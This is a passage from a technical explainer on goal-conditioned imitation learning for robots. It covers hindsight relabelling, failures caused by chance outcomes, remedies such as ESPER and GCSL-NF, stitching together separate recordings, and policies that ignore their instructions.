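| Part of the state that the observation omits | No | How fast the car ahead is moving |
| A pause or slow reaction | No | How long the hand has already waited at the handle |

A goal may not capture everything a person intends. A person may want to open a drawer slowly, but a picture of the open drawer looks the same however fast it opened. Lynch and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their method. A written instruction, or a command recorded with each demonstration, could specify the speed.

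A goal can also leave out time. In GCSL, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, which neither the state nor the goal includes. Ghosh and colleagues found that their policies did well without this information. Adding it made training faster on the spacecraft task but worse on the block-pushing task, where the policy explored less effectively. So information that the best policy would use does not always help a policy that is still learning.

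### When a goal can replace memory

We can't tell from the driving and play experiments how far a goal reduces the need for history, because neither varied the two separately. None of Codevilla and colleagues' networks received earlier images, and all of Lynch and colleagues' policies were recurrent networks with the same architecture. A clean comparison would train one network on the same recordings with neither history nor a goal, with each alone, and with both.

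Two earlier results are relevant, although neither experiment used a goal image or an instruction. Giving Swamy and colleagues' simulated ant the target speed lowered prediction errors with and without history. Giving Sobol Mark and colleagues' short-chunk policies the number of button presses helped even though they already had past images. Both results support the idea that giving a policy a hidden quantity directly is safer than having it infer the quantity from its past.

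In the push-and-return task, the block can start on either side of the table. The instruction "put it back" is the same for both sides, so a policy that sees only the current image has to guess which side to return the block to. A goal image showing the block on the left would remove the guess, because the person who supplied it remembered where the block started and the policy doesn't have to.

But the same picture is a problem at the start of the run, when the block is already on the left. The scene matches the goal, so a policy trained to reach pictured states gets no signal to move the block. The robot needs two goals in turn, first the block in the centre and then the block on the left. Switching between them requires keeping track of the stage, which systems such as MemER do with a high-level model.

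## When does conditioning on goals fail?

Hindsight relabelling treats each recorded action as a good way to reach whatever state came later. This is reasonable if an action always has the same result, which Ghosh and colleagues assumed for their guarantee. If the result depends on chance, a poor action can get credit for a lucky outcome.

### A lucky action looks like a good one

Suppose a robot can get a ball into a cup by carrying it, which always works, or by throwing it, which works one time in ten. In 1,000 recorded runs, people mostly threw the ball.

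| Action | Runs | Ball in the cup | Ball elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Throw | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Relabelling gives the goal "ball in the cup" to the 190 runs that ended that way. Of these, 100 are carries, so a policy trained on them carries the ball with probability 100/190, or 52.6%. Carrying always works and throwing works 10% of the time, so the policy's success rate is 0.526 + 0.474 × 0.1, or 57.4%. That is three times the people's rate of 19%, but below the 100% it would reach by always carrying the ball. Relabelling turns the 810 missed throws into successful demonstrations of how to put the ball somewhere else, so they don't make the policy less likely to throw when the goal is the cup.

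More recordings of the same people would not change the 52.6%. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such a policy learns from unlimited data. In the notation for goals, it is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the behaviour in the recordings. The policy multiplies how often people took an action by how often it worked. To reach the goal as reliably as possible, it should ignore β and take the action with the highest P(g | s, a).

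The robot can correct this by collecting new runs while aiming for the cup and training only on those. After one round, its odds of carrying the ball rise tenfold, and it carries the ball 92% of the time. A second round raises this to 99%. GCSL, Ghosh and colleagues' method, also trains on its earlier data, which slows the correction. With equal numbers of old and new runs, the robot carries the ball 82% of the time after one round.

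Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied policies that receive a *return*, the total reward they should earn, instead of a goal. *RvS* (2021) treats goals and returns as two kinds of outcome a policy can be conditioned on, and luck affects both in the same way.

Conditioning on goals can fail even when outcomes are only slightly random. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε but appears in the recordings with probability only ε. A bad action succeeds with probability ε and appears with probability 1 − ε. The goal-conditioned policy picks the good action exactly half the time, however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, it succeeds in 50% of runs, while always picking the good action would succeed in 99%.

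They also prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the return it is asked for:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the largest probability that an action does not have its usual result, α is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In the example, α is about 2ε, so ε/α stays near one half as ε shrinks. If ε is exactly zero and α is positive, the bound is zero.

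### Asking only for what the agent controls

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that are equally common in the training data. One always pays 1. Another, a gamble, pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. One third of the runs that earned 1 came from the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

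They prove that a policy trained this way on unlimited data can reliably achieve an outcome z only if

P(next state | past) = P(next state | past, the run ends in z)

at every step. This means that knowing how a run ended must not change the probabilities of what the environment does along the way. The cup fails this test, because a throw lands in the cup 10% of the time in general but 100% of the time among runs with that label. Paster and colleagues name final states, the usual kind of goal, as outcomes that often depend on chance.

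Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with an average over similar runs.

1. Sort the runs into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next state with the help of the cluster label, and the clustering is trained to make the label useless for this. The label must still help to predict the agent's actions.
2. Compute the average return for each cluster.
3. Train the policy on the recorded actions, with that average as the requested outcome.

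In the ball example, a perfect clustering would separate carries from throws, with averages of 1 and 0.1. A policy conditioned on 1 would then always carry the ball.

The table shows each method's best average score, where 1.0 is the highest possible. In Connect Four, the opponent acts partly at random, and 2048 is a puzzle game with random tiles. CQL is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action.

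| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the improvement suggests that luck was a serious problem in these games. Paster and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't show up in common benchmarks because most are nearly deterministic. However, these experiments used returns. With goals, the policy would need an average success rate for every goal someone might choose, which is harder to estimate.

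### Learning from missed goals

When a robot practises by itself, GCSL discards the goal the robot was trying to reach and relabels each attempt with the place it ended up. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that this lets bad habits reinforce themselves. If a rover tends to wander, GCSL treats its wandering as successful trips, and the next policy imitates them.

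GCSL-NF (NF stands for "negative feedback") trains a network on every run twice, once with the relabelled goal and once with the original goal. The network estimates the probability that an action will lead to a given goal. For the relabelled goal, training pushes the estimate towards 1, because the run counts as a success. For the original goal, training pushes it towards a score for how close the run's final state came to that goal. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimate.

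If all 1,000 runs with the ball had been aimed at the cup, fitting the original-goal part alone would give estimates of 1 for carrying and 0.1 for throwing, because the missed throws would count. The robot would then always carry the ball.

Closeness is hard to judge when states are images or laser scans. Two places on either side of a wall may be a metre apart on a map but a long drive apart for the robot. The method therefore learns a similarity score from the robot's own runs, which counts states as close if the robot tends to visit them within a short time of each other. An error in this score would lead the method to treat the wrong actions as bad. The final state is also a crude measure of the actions in a long run, since a good early action may be followed by a bad late one. To limit this problem, the method gives earlier actions less weight.

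The paper reports that GCSL-NF matched or outperformed the leading methods based on GCSL and on hindsight experience replay, and that it overcame biased starting policies. GCSL-NF can't be applied directly to recordings of people playing, because nobody recorded what those people were trying to do.

Relabelled actions can also be poor even when the outcome didn't depend on luck. Someone who walks twice round a room before leaving demonstrates a way to reach the door, but it includes an unnecessary detour. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, tested whether copying such actions helps a learner that can already estimate how far it is from a goal.

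That learner used *Q-learning* with relabelled goals, which learns a value Q(s, a, g), roughly minus the number of steps needed to reach g after taking action a. Zhang and Stadie compared it with cloning alone, with Q-learning plus a cloning loss on every relabelled action, and with a selective version that copies an action only if, by the learner's own values, it brings the goal closer by more than a set threshold. The table shows success rates in per cent on five tasks from the GCSL paper, averaged over five training runs.

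| Method | Four rooms | Spacecraft | Pushing | Door | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone (GCSL) | 78.3 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| Q-learning | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 83.8 | 20.2 |
| Q-learning, copying every action | 82.9 | 35.3 | 52.6 | 76.4 | 16.9 |
| Q-learning, copying selected actions | 96.3 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 88.6 | 27.9 |

Copying every action lowered the average on all five tasks, but only the drop on the spacecraft task was clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Copying selected actions gave the best average on every task. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that copying an erratic demonstrator barely helped their trial-and-error learner.

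### The goals people ask for

During training, the goal is always a state that the recorded run later reached, but in use a person chooses it. A goal-conditioned policy can therefore face two kinds of distribution shift at once, because its own actions may take it to unfamiliar states and the person may ask for goals that seldom followed those states in the data.

Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the data does, as in the earlier bounds. Let G be the corresponding ratio for goals, so G = 20 means that people ask for any goal from any state at most 20 times as often as the recordings reached it from there. If ε is the error on the relabelled data, the error in use is at most CGε. With C = 5, G = 20 and ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.1, a hundred times the training error. If people ask for a goal from a state it never followed in the data, G is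 infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error in use, however low the training error.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a related result for returns. Their bound grows with C/α, where α is now the smallest probability across states that a recorded run went on to earn the requested return. The guarantee therefore weakens when a policy is asked for a higher return than its demonstrators usually achieved.

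In one example with no randomness in the environment, one route gives a reward of 1 for each correct action, but the demonstrator acts correctly there only 10% of the time. A second route gives 0.5 for each correct action, and the demonstrator acts correctly there half the time. Modest returns mostly come from the second route, so a policy conditioned on a modest return is more likely to take that route, even though the first can give a higher return. Only a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps, rules out the second route, and fewer than one in 10^(H/2) recorded runs reach it. For a task of 20 steps, that is less than one run in ten billion.

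A robot's own practice can have the same problem. If it rarely touches the block, nearly all its relabelled goals show the block where it started, while people ask it to move the block somewhere else. Zhang and Stadie measured the share of runs in which the object ended in a different position from where it started. In their simulated robot-arm tasks, this share often rose before the success rate did.

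The obvious remedy is to practise on the goals people will request, since even failed attempts tend to produce more relevant data than random movements. Goals should also look like those in training. If a person places the block by hand and photographs it, the picture may not show the robot's arm, which appeared in every goal image in training.

Value-learning methods can also train on goals that the run did not reach. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) drew half the goals for one of their methods from later in the same run and half at random. Plain cloning can't use a random goal, because the recorded action doesn't demonstrate how to reach it.

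### Joining parts of different recordings

Suppose half the recorded walks through a house go from the kitchen through the hall to the garden, and half go from the bedroom through the hall to the street. Together they show how to get from the kitchen to the street, but no single recording does. Combining them to find such a route is called *stitching*.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains why relabelling doesn't reliably produce this ability. A memoryless clone with no goal would choose either exit from the hall half the time, so a quarter of its walks would lead from the kitchen to the street. It would visit each room as often as the people did, as the occupancy theorem implies, but some of its walks would join rooms that no recorded walk joined. The relabelled data never pair the kitchen with the street as a goal.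 If the kitchen also has a door to the cellar, a goal-conditioned policy told to reach the street may take it, and unlimited recordings of the same walks would not correct that.

The training data includes the starting place and the goal separately but never as a pair, so this problem differs from ordinary generalisation to new examples from the same source.

Ghugare and colleagues found that a popular set of maze recordings for testing stitching already contained most of the test pairings. They therefore made new recordings for six simulated tasks, in which a point or a four-legged ant moved through mazes of three sizes. The recorded agents each stayed within one of several overlapping regions of the maze. To reach the test goals, the policies had to cross from one region into another.

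An ordinary network that received the current state and goal performed poorly in the tests, and so did Decision Transformer, which also receives past states and actions. Ten times as much data barely improved Decision Transformer on the point mazes, and extra layers made no difference. History didn't help here because the past of a run that starts in the kitchen doesn't show what lies beyond the hall.

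Their remedy creates the missing pairings during training.

1. Before training starts, group all recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. During training, choose some of the examples at random. For each of these, with goal g, pick another state w from the same cluster as g, usually from a different run.
3. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's own run.

In the house, a step from the kitchen towards the hall is relabelled with the hall as one of its goals. A walk from the bedroom also passes through the hall and later reaches the street, so the kitchen step can also be used as an example of how to get to the street. Adding such examples improved both kinds of policy on five of the six maze tasks. On four tasks with images, it improved the ordinary network on all four and Decision Transformer on three.

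The method depends on a good measure of distance. If the measure groups two places on opposite sides of a wall, the method creates an impossible route. A single round joins only two runs, so it gives poorer coverage of routes that need several joins.

Reinforcement learning can also join runs. *Temporal-difference learning* updates the value of a state using the estimated value of the next one, so data about the hall from one run can improve the value of the kitchen in another. *Monte Carlo* methods use only what happened later in the same run, and researchers had commonly assumed they couldn't stitch. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested both on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them on targets.

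In one test, the agent trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference method was nearly perfect, while the two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method's success rate fell to 0%. Agents sometimes moved one box towards the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement they had never seen in training.

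In another test, the agent trained with one of three boxes already on its target, then had to move all three. Most Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as they had in training. Larger networks for estimating values further narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method.

This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that larger models don't help, but the experiments trained their agents differently. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents learned values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience, while Decision Transformer cloned a fixed set of recordings. The newer results weaken the claim that stitching requires temporal-difference learning, but they don't show that a larger cloned policy will stitch.

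For a cloned policy, it may be simpler to split the goal into steps. If a planner sets the hall as the first goal and then the street, it uses only pairings of state and goal that the policy was trained on. Codevilla and colleagues' route planner similarly gave the car one turn at a time.

### When the policy ignores the goal

A policy can also ignore a good goal. Suppose a robot's recordings contain 100 scenes with an open drawer. In 98 of them the instruction was "close the drawer", and in two it was "put the cup in the drawer". A policy that always closes the drawer is right in 98% of these scenes, and it scores the same on held-out recordings. If people then ask for the two tasks equally often, the policy is right only half the time.

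If every recorded scene came with only one instruction, the policy could ignore the instruction and predict the actions just as well. The term that knowing the goal removes from the variance formula for goals would be zero. More recordings of the same kind would not help, just as they could not separate a brake light from braking when the two always matched.

History can make this worse. Once the robot arm has started towards the cup, its movement shows which instruction the person was following. If this is clear after ten steps of a 100-step run, a policy with history can predict the actions in the other 90 without the instruction. In a rollout, the policy may make the first movement without regard to the instruction and then treat that movement as evidence of what it was asked to do. This is the same error as in the slot-machine problem, where the learner treated its own pull as the choice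 of an expert who knew which lever to pull.

Copycat behaviour is a shortcut similar to ignoring the instruction. In both cases, an easy input predicts the recorded action so well that training gives the policy little reason to use the input that matters. But copying fails because the policy's own actions replace the expert's in its history, whereas a policy that ignores its instruction can fail on the first step, when a familiar scene comes with a different request. DAgger therefore helps with ignored instructions only if the practice runs include such pairings.

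In Codevilla and colleagues' branched network, the turn command selects the branch, so the network can't ignore it. The network that took the command as an input missed more turns, possibly because it sometimes ignored the command, but poor steering could also have caused the misses. Separate branches are practical for four commands, but not for every sentence a person might say to a robot.

For written instructions, the more general remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. If the two drawer instructions are equally common, a policy that ignores them loses half its accuracy in training, so training strongly favours using the words. Play recordings have this advantage after relabelling, because the same desk appears with many different goals.

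*Vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, can achieve a high success rate without using the instruction if each test scene always comes with the same one. To test for this directly, researchers can keep the scene fixed, change the instruction to another task the robot can do, and record which task it performs. If the robot carries out the old task, the scene is probably controlling its behaviour. If it performs neither task, the model may be responding to the new instruction without having learned to do that task from this starting position.
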